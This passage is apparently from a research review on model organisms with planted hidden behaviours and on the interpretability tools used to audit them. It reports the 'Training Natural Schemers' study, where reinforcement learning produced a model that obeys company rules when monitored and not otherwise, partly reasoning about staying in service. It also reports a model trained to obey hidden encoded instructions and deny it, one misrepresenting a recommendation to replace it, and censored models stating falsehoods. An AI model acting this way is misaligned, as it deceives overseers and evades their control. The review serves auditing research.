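This seventh version, called *integrated*, approximates an assistant whose developer used slightly slanted preference data without noticing. It needs far more training than the usual methods. The integrated submarine model trained on about 385,000 examples, compared with 1,040 for the version trained only on submarine transcripts.

After adjusting the training to match the models, Szablewski and colleagues checked the quirk rates on 435 new prompts. The targets were roughly 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and between 75% and 80% for submarines, which ordinary OLMo already brought up 21% of the time. They also had a language model look for the quirk in the organisms' ordinary answers, without telling it what the quirk was. It could partly identify the quirk in the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so they left the document-trained submarine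 models out of the main comparison.

They then tried four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the *Jacobian lens*, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information. In the main tests, they applied all four to the difference between the organism and a reference model.

The submarine models show how much the training method mattered. This table lists the logit lens results for OLMo's last layer. Its final column gives the average probability that the lens assigned to words related to the quirk.

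| How the model learnt the quirk | How often it showed the quirk | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO afterwards, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO afterwards, quirk data only | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, quirk data only | 75.2% | 68.7% |

A user would see about the same amount of submarine talk from all five models, but the traces of training were about 20 times as readable in the last model as in the first. Reading the traces also depends on having something to subtract. When the researchers applied the lens to the last model alone, the probability on related words fell from 68.7% to about 0.001%.

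### No method was always easiest to read

The ranking of the training methods changed from quirk to quirk. With the logit lens, the cake models trained on documents gave the strongest readings, but the Italian food models trained on documents gave some of the weakest. Many of these readings were too close to the noise to rank precisely. Activation oracles and steering gave inconsistent rankings too.

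Changing the base model could also change the ranking of the methods. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 1B. For Italian food, the methods ranked in much the same order on both models when measured with activation oracles and steering. The rankings for the cake facts were quite different, and the results for submarines were mixed.

The researchers also trained a second set of submarine models on entirely synthetic examples instead of ones adapted from existing datasets. The quirk and its frequency stayed about the same, but the new models were generally harder to interpret.

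Mixing in unrelated data hides a quirk less reliably than Minder and colleagues' results suggest. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, using activation oracles on OLMo, it made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in four. The results may differ partly because the two studies matched their models differently. Minder and colleagues kept the amount of fine-tuning data fixed, so the diluted models may have learnt the planted behaviour less strongly. Szablewski and colleagues trained a model further if the extra data had weakened its quirk.

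The integrated models were more consistently hard to read, with the lowest or second-lowest score in essentially every comparison using activation oracles or steering. The exception is the logit lens on Italian food, where the integrated model scored high, but at a layer where the researchers judged all the Italian food readings to be no better than noise.

Szablewski and colleagues don't establish why integrated models are harder to read, but Minder and colleagues' overfitting explanation would fit. When more than 97% of the preference data has nothing to do with submarines, a constant bias towards submarines helps a model little in training, and the unrelated data will tend to correct it. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks planted even earlier in training to be harder still to detect.

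### Learning the quirk from another model

Distillation used much less computing and made quirks just as hard to read. Szablewski and colleagues had each organism answer prompts about its trigger subject, then trained an ordinary model, the *student*, on the answers. The student always had a different base from its teacher, so OLMo organisms had Gemma students and vice versa. The researchers trained 96 students, including some whose teachers had only been instructed to show the quirk, and also matched their quirk rates.

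Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained organisms but 16.3% of the time in students of those organisms. The teacher's training made a large difference:

| Models tested with activation oracles | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Students of transcript-trained organisms | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained organisms | 21.7% |
| Integrated DPO organisms | 10.8% |
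| Students of organisms given DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO organisms | 4.8% |

One possible explanation is that the usual training data has an odd style, which organisms absorb along with the quirk. A student, by contrast, learns only from its teacher's answers, in which the quirk appears among otherwise normal writing. Subject alone can't explain the difference, because the unmixed submarine student still trained only on answers to prompts about military subjects.

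Prasanna and colleagues' copies of AuditBench organisms, by contrast, were more likely to reveal the planted behaviour under questioning. The two results are compatible because Szablewski and colleagues instead tested whether a quirk was readable from activations. Distillation can therefore make the same behaviour easier to find with one kind of tool and harder with another.

### How far the Lottery results go

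The models in this study are far smaller than current assistants, and may be too small to support behaviour much more complicated than talking about submarines. The quirks are harmless, and the researchers didn't train the models to deny them. A model with 70 billion weights that conceals sabotage might store its objective differently, and these experiments don't show whether that would make the objective easier or harder to read.

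Matching also controls for only one aspect of behaviour. Two models can mention submarines equally often but differ in how much they say about them. And because the researchers gave each quirk a single target rate, they can't tell how much readability depends on that rate. The submarine models showed their quirk most frequently and were often the easiest to read, but that may be because of the subject rather than the rate.

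The researchers repeated the training with two other data orders and got similar scores, which is evidence that the differences were not accidents of training. However, they did this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to read in most versions, so most of its scores were close to zero and had little room to vary.

About 36% of the unrelated conversations that the researchers mixed into the transcript and DPO training were accidental duplicates, so the models probably saw less variety than intended. The mixing results are therefore weaker evidence than the comparison between integrated and ordinary training, which doesn't depend on those conversations.

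Even with these limits, the study gives good reason to doubt that a tool's score on one kind of organism shows how good the tool is. The same tool can score many times higher on one kind of organism than on another, even when the quirk and its frequency are the same.

### What is left of a tool's ranking

Szablewski and colleagues don't rank their four tools, whose scores are on different scales. AuditBench's tools can be ranked, and scaffolded text completion comes first, largely because it does well on the document-trained models. An auditor who chose tools by overall rank would be assuming that a real hidden objective resembles one learnt from documents.

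Subtracting a reference model generally still helps when the training method changes, as long as there is any signal above the noise. This is hard to do on a real system because, as Szablewski and colleagues point out, many leading models have no natural reference to subtract. A developer could subtract an earlier checkpoint, but the difference would then include everything else the model had learnt since.

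Methods that detect narrow training are also useful when narrow training is the actual threat. If someone secretly fine-tuned a public model to favour a company's products, the marks would be real evidence, and an auditor with the original model could look for them. Kocher and colleagues recommend their method as an early step in any audit, which makes sense because it needs few resources. An auditor who found no marks would learn much less about objectives that emerged during a developer's own training.

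A tool that fails to find a planted quirk would not necessarily miss a natural one, because some organisms may be artificially hard. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the Lottery organisms and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had stayed closer to their base model. Its score had a correlation of 0.76 with the organism's score on a test of general knowledge. Narrow training can thus leave traces that help a tool and also do damage that hinders it, so the overall effect could be to raise or lower the tool's score.

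One way to reduce the problem is to compare organisms with models that had similar training but didn't acquire the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* does this with five pairs of models that differ only in whether they have the hidden behaviour. Any mark left by fine-tuning in general should appear in both members of a pair, so a tool can't use it to tell them apart. The study also tests its method on behaviours nobody planted, including the apparent distress of Google's Gemma 3 27B after several turns of conversation and the tendency of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it has run code when it can't. These are bad habits more than hidden objectives, but they came from ordinary training, so the method can't be detecting them through marks left by planting.

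## Damage done by planting an objective, and attempts at more natural organisms

Planting an objective can make a model worse at things unrelated to that objective. This damage can give auditors clues that a real assistant wouldn't, and it can also remove evidence. Wang and colleagues describe organisms that follow a hidden rule to recommend whether to buy a car. The builders trained them to reply only "yes" or "no", and they give no reason when asked to explain a decision. An auditor learns nothing from asking, even though the model isn't concealing anything.

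### Tests of public organisms

In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment published results from two or three weeks of exploratory tests on three public collections of altered models. The first is AuditBench, the second contains models trained to play characters, such as a poetic or a loving one, and the third contains models that started to misbehave generally after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The researchers compared the models with their base models on general knowledge, following precise instructions, refusing harmless requests, predicting ordinary web text and the coherence of their preferences.

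Most of the organisms did well on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but they followed instructions much less reliably and were worse at predicting web text, and almost all of them lost preference coherence. A builder who ran only MMLU would have missed this damage. None of the organisms came close to its base model on all the tests.

The measure of coherence, called *μ-decisiveness*, uses a method from *Utility Engineering* (2025). Researchers repeatedly ask a model which of two items it prefers. They then fit a statistical model in which each item x has a utility that varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

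P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Decisiveness is the average, over pairs of items, of

|2P(x ≻ y) − 1|

If a model always picks whichever item comes first, swapping the order gives each item half of the choices, so P is 0.5 and the pair scores 0. If the model picks the same item 90% of the time, the pair scores 0.8, regardless of which item it is. Training can therefore change what a model prefers without lowering its decisiveness.

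Becoming less decisive is a particular problem for organisms that stand in for models with their own aims. Such models should have fairly stable preferences, so an organism that chooses almost at random differs from them in an important way.

Arcadia Alignment also found two more obvious faults. The Qwen version of the AuditBench model that defers to users used the reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, and otherwise produced junk or skipped the reasoning before its answer. Its base model used the format correctly every time.

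The other fault was that document-trained models repeated their training material when nobody had asked about it. When asked what inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model gave the communication patterns of PRISM-4, the fictitious AI in its training documents, as the answer. Of 18,584 completions from the document-trained Qwen models, generated without a system prompt mentioning PRISM-4, 15.2% referred to PRISM-4 or its fictitious developer. The researchers examined 300 of these leaks and judged 41% unrelated to the prompt. About half of the unrelated ones also described the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact.

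If those 300 are typical, about 3% of all completions described the planted behaviour for no reason. An auditor could find the behaviour by reading about a hundred completions, without special tools.

### How much of the damage is real

One of AuditBench's builders replied that the team had trained its models without reasoning because it is harder to make a model keep a secret when it reasons first. They had made a new conversation format for the Qwen models with no place for reasoning, which probably explains why those models later used the normal format badly. They had also done little with the Qwen models, and all of AuditBench's main results came from Llama.

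Another reader thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, because a chat model doesn't need to be good at predicting web text and the drops in general knowledge were small. The models that lost the most had been trained to be poetic, flattering or funny, so nobody should expect them to answer exam questions plainly. The reader thought the organisms were still about as good at being assistants as could be expected, but that their quirks were too noticeable for a hard auditing test. The reader accepted that the loss of decisiveness might be a real problem.

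Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, tested decisiveness on Llama as well. They planted four AuditBench behaviours using the benchmark's document recipe and measured the models before any training against confession. Average decisiveness fell from 0.85 to 0.42 on Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.65 to 0.33 on Qwen3-14B. For Llama, this means the average probability of choosing the item it favoured fell from 92% to 71%. The lack of reasoning in AuditBench's training may explain Qwen's broken reasoning, but it can't explain Llama's drop in decisiveness, since Llama 3.3 has no reasoning format to break. The result covers only models trained on documents, so it is weaker evidence about those trained on transcripts.

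Nutter and colleagues also found a kind of damage they call *reality drift*, in which a model comes to treat invented things as real even though its training documents never mentioned them. They asked models whether people, companies and products were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Ordinary Qwen gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. After it was trained on documents about an unrelated behaviour, the average was 55%.

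This could mislead a researcher who uses an organism to study how dishonesty spreads. If a model trained to lie about one subject starts making false statements about others, the lying may have spread, or the documents may have damaged the model's ability to distinguish true from false.

### Three criteria for an organism

Wang and colleagues argue that builders should stop judging an organism only by whether it shows the planted behaviour. They propose three criteria:

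- *Installation*: the model shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise.
- *Capability*: it keeps its general knowledge, its quality in conversation and any expertise in the relevant field.
- *Naturalness*: its written reasoning and its activations don't give it away on unrelated prompts.

To measure how natural the reasoning is, they have the organism and its base model solve the same school maths problems. A language model sees labelled examples from each, then guesses which model wrote a new solution. If it is right with probability d, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1, so chance accuracy scores 1 and 77% accuracy scores 0.46. For activations, they take the difference between the organism's and the base model's activations on ordinary web text, as in the work on traces of narrow fine-tuning, and count how many of the words derived from this difference are relevant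 to the planted behaviour.

Wang and colleagues first applied the criteria to 80 of the car-buying organisms from an earlier project called Pando, whose builders had used supervised fine-tuning on a model with about two billion weights. They retrained all 80 with DPO on the same hidden rules and required each to follow its rule at least 95% of the time on new examples. Conversation quality was 86% of the base model's for the originals and about 94% for the retrained versions. Naturalness of reasoning rose from 47% to about 88%. So a builder can plant the same rule about as reliably with much less damage.

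DPO penalises a model for drifting from its starting point, but this may not explain the improvement. When Wang and colleagues added a similar penalty to supervised fine-tuning in a later experiment, capability and naturalness hardly changed. For the medical biases described below, DPO alone often failed to plant the behaviour or left the model unable to give a usable answer, until the researchers added a term that directly raised the probability of the preferred answer.

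### Moving part of the way back

Scaling down a low-rank adapter moves a model part of the way back to its base. Wang and colleagues recommend this as a finishing step, which they call *merging*:

W = (1 − q)W_base + qW_trained

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 after training. With q at 0.8, the merged value is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.58. The merged model keeps 80% of the change to every weight, but the planted behaviour won't necessarily fall by 20%. The model outputs whichever answer scores highest, so the smaller change may still be enough to put the planted answer first.

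They tested this on a new set of organisms with medical biases, built on Llama 3.1 8B. One version chooses aggressive treatment for young patients whether or not their condition calls for it. To count as biased, it had to choose the aggressive option for at least 60% of young patients and at most 30% of older patients in otherwise identical cases. In the example they trace in detail, the unmerged organism chose it for 72% of young patients. At q = 0.8 the figure was essentially unchanged at about 75%, but at 0.6 and below the model no longer met the 60% requirement. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% towards 97% of the base model's.

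A builder could therefore undo some of the damage with almost no extra work by trying several values of q. The average benefit was smaller than in this example. Across the age-bias organisms that passed the installation test, medical accuracy was 92% of the base model's with merging and 88% without it. For the race and gender biases, DPO had done little damage, so there was little for merging to repair.

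Nutter and colleagues try to avoid the damage in the first place. In a method they call *grafting*, they train the document adapter on the pretrained model, before it has learnt to be an assistant. They then add the resulting change in weights, Δ, to the finished assistant:

θ_grafted = θ_assistant + Δ = θ_pretrained + Δ + (θ_assistant − θ_pretrained)

The right-hand side shows the reasoning. The result approximates a model trained on the documents before its normal assistant training, without the need to repeat that training.

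Grafted Llama models had an average decisiveness of 0.73, compared with 0.42 for models trained in the usual way, and were much better at telling real things from invented ones. But they also showed the planted behaviour much less, scoring 43 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 75 for the models trained in the usual way and 27 for ordinary Llama. A model that has barely changed will have little damage, so this comparison makes grafting look better than it is.

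The results after KTO training against confession are more convincing. That training includes demonstrations of the behaviour, and it brought the two kinds of Llama model within about two points of each other. The grafted models were still more decisive, by 12 points on a 100-point scale. On Qwen, grafting also preserved decisiveness after KTO, but the grafted models were worse at following instructions.

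### Less damage can make a quirk easier to read

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that less damaged organisms are easier to audit, even though they have fewer oddities to notice. The evidence comes from logit lens results on the Lottery organisms and from tests of nine tools on the 80 car-buying organisms before and after retraining. The logit lens tended to improve most on the organisms whose general knowledge and conversation recovered most. Changes in the four measures of damage and naturalness accounted for 25% of the variation in how much it improved, beyond what the complexity of the rule explained.

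Two of the Lottery organisms each gave false baking advice about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other got stuck repeating itself. The logit lens showed more baking-related words in the one that answered normally.

Damage may disrupt the ordinary processing that the logit lens depends on, but the traces that Minder and colleagues found give a tool something extra to detect. The medical organisms show that the balance between these effects is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on 163 of them. Among models with the race bias, those with better medical accuracy gave more relevant readings (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the age bias, those with better conversation quality gave less relevant readings (−0.49), and the gender bias showed a similar pattern (−0.40). These are correlations, and nobody has shown that repairing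 a model changes how relevant its readings are. A researcher therefore can't adjust a tool's score on a damaged organism to estimate the tool's score on a healthy one.

### Whether to mix in other data

Minder and colleagues recommended mixing unrelated data into an organism's training to weaken the traces it leaves. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to, because it made the model's reasoning less natural in all six comparisons of their medical organisms. The organisms picked up the style of the added conversations. Models trained on a heavily formatted set used bullet points in 11% of their maths solutions, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Models trained on a terse set wrote solutions about half as long.

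The mixture had no benefit to offset this, because the activations of the unmixed medical organisms already showed almost no trace of the planted bias. The reason is probably their training data, which included matched cases with a different kind of patient, where the ordinary response was correct. Training would therefore have penalised a constant push towards the biased answer. The models were also trained only on the chosen option, which left them little text to learn from.

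The extra data may, however, be worth adding for document-trained organisms, because Wang and colleagues confirmed that those trained on false baking facts have strong traces. A builder could also have the base model write the extra answers, which should avoid introducing another source's style.

### Organisms that lose their objective

Some auditing methods fine-tune the suspect model to make it more honest and then ask it what it is hiding. Testing these methods requires an organism that keeps its planted behaviour through the extra training, and many don't.

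In 2026, researchers tested this on a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to obey encoded instructions hidden in a user's message and to deny having done so. It obeyed 81% of the hidden instructions and admitted to them 0.6% of the time. They then gave the model a published form of honesty training, in which a model practises admitting that its answers to quiz questions were wrong.

Admissions rose to 59%, but the model now obeyed only 8% of the hidden instructions, so most of its confessions were to something it had not done. It also confessed in 28% of conversations that contained no hidden instruction.

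Training on just 500 examples of ordinary instruction-following also reduced obedience to about 8%, so the effect wasn't specific to honesty training. A simpler organism, which had learnt never to say a certain word, said it in 175 of 200 tests after training on 4,000 ordinary examples. A model trained on documents to flatter the user went from doing so in 22 of 25 answers to doing so in none. A model trained to believe a false claim about a well-known singer retained its training somewhat better, but the share of answers reflecting the belief still fell from 77% to 29%.

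One reader suggested that this is ordinary forgetting. The planted behaviour doesn't help the model predict the new examples, so training does nothing to preserve it. The reader expected changes to a model's existing knowledge to last longer than entirely new additions, which fits the result for the singer.

Researchers who test such a method should therefore measure the planted behaviour again afterwards, and count only confessions from models that still show it. Prasanna and colleagues train a separate copy to imitate the suspect model and leave the original unchanged, so an auditor can still check whether the original does what the copy confessed to.

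### Letting reinforcement learning produce the behaviour

A more ambitious way to make an organism natural is to plant only the ingredients and see whether ordinary training turns them into something worse. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tried this with *scheming*, in which a model does what its developers want when it thinks they are watching and otherwise pursues its own goals.

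The researchers started with Kimi K2.6, a model with downloadable weights, and gave it four traits. It aims to help as many people as possible over time, treats rules as means to an end, judges risks by the evidence, and can work out whether someone is monitoring it. They planted the first three traits with 11,298 synthetic documents, none of which mentioned oversight, and reinforced them with examples of agentic work. They taught the fourth separately, mostly with pairs of examples in which the model found that it was being monitored in one and not in the other, then took exactly the same actions in both.

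The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning in three settings where a company rule conflicts with helping the user. In one, the model is a sales assistant whose company tells it to sell everyone the expensive plan, even though the free plan always meets the customer's needs. The reward is 1 if the model sells the expensive plan and 0 if it doesn't.

Every training conversation was monitored, and this is the crux of the experiment. A model that always obeys the company and one that obeys only when monitored earn exactly the same reward, so the reward gives no reason to prefer either. The researchers measured the difference with what they call the *oversight flip*:

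flip = P(obeys | monitored) − P(obeys | not monitored)

| Company rule | Flip before reinforcement learning | Flip after |
|---|---|---|
| Sell everyone the expensive plan | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Skip the error checks on free users' code | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Send sensitive questions to a weaker model | 0.18 | 0.43 |

The model had learnt to obey when monitored and mostly kept helping users when it wasn't. A control model without the first three traits had much smaller flips after the same reinforcement learning, so those traits were needed for the larger flips.

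This organism is more realistic than most in some important ways. Nobody showed it an example of scheming or rewarded it for scheming over plain obedience. It lost much less decisiveness than the organisms Arcadia Alignment tested, and its scores on most standard safety tests would probably not have alarmed a developer.

The result was still far from accidental. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose the four traits because they expected scheming to follow from them, and planted them with the usual synthetic documents. In each setting, they also chose the wording of the users' requests that produced the most promising reasoning before reinforcement learning. Longer training sometimes undid the effect. With the rule about sensitive questions, the flip had fallen to 0.06 or less in three of four runs by step 18. The experiment shows that a reward that doesn't favour scheming can still strengthen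 it, but it provides little evidence about how often this would happen in a developer's own training.

The researchers also know less about what their model learnt than AuditBench's builders know about theirs. A large flip can mean that a model schemes, or that it is gradually learning to obey everywhere and so far does so mainly when monitored. In the sales setting, the control model had a flip of 0.35 before reinforcement learning, larger than the organism's 0.10, but in its reasoning it mostly deferred to company policy.

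To tell these apart, the researchers had a language model read the reasoning and classify the motive, but they haven't yet checked its classifications against human judgements. They also repeated the sales experiment on Qwen3.8-27B and compared the motives in two runs with similarly large flips. In one, more than 95% of the reasoning was about staying in service to help future users. In the other, about 80% was simply about following the policy. An auditor who reported that the model obeys in order to keep helping people would be right about the first run and apparently wrong about the second, although the model behaves almost identically in both.

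It is also unclear how general the learnt aim is. Training in any one of the three settings produced large flips in the other two. But on a separate test, where an agent summarises a spreadsheet that recommends replacing that agent, reinforcement learning reduced how often the organism misrepresented the recommendation, from 13% of runs to between 5% and 11%.

### Models that are already dishonest

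Researchers can avoid planting anything by using a model that a developer has already trained to mislead people. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models, which often refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects or make false statements about them. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs, for example, Qwen3 usually gives a false account but occasionally a true one, which is evidence that the model contains accurate information that its usual answers omit.

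They wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics with a language model's help, and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to adjust their methods and 90 for the test. To find out what a truthful answer should contain, they asked GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times and broke its answers into separate facts. They kept a fact if it appeared at least three times and a third model confirmed it, which left more than 1,500 facts. Another model then checked whether each of Qwen's answers mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact.

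Several methods made the models more truthful, but none eliminated the falsehoods. These methods included showing the models truthful answers to unrelated questions and fine-tuning them to be honest about other subjects. When the researchers asked a censored model whether something it had written was false, it answered almost as accurately as an uncensored model.

Traces and damage from planting an objective can't explain these results, because the dishonesty came from the developer's own training of a working product. But the researchers no longer have an answer key they wrote themselves. They chose GPT-4.1-mini because its abilities are similar to the Qwen models', but it may not know the same facts. If a Qwen model never mentions a fact, it may be suppressing it or may never have learnt it, so the most that a perfect method could extract is unknown. False statements are also ambiguous,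 because a model trained on censored material might believe some of them.

Censored models are also a poor test of whether an auditor can discover an unknown objective. The researchers already know which subjects to ask about, and the censorship is a pattern of answers the developer wanted, with no sign that the model pursues an aim elsewhere. Censored models are better suited to testing lie detectors and methods for getting a model to tell the truth.

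These censored models have a particular advantage for testing methods based on fine-tuning. The facts they suppress probably came from pretraining, and they remain when the censorship is removed. The model can then give a true answer, whereas an organism that has lost its planted behaviour no longer has anything to reveal. The natural dishonesty seems to be brittle too, since researchers who worked with these models found that ordinary instruction data loosened the censorship about as well as honesty training did.
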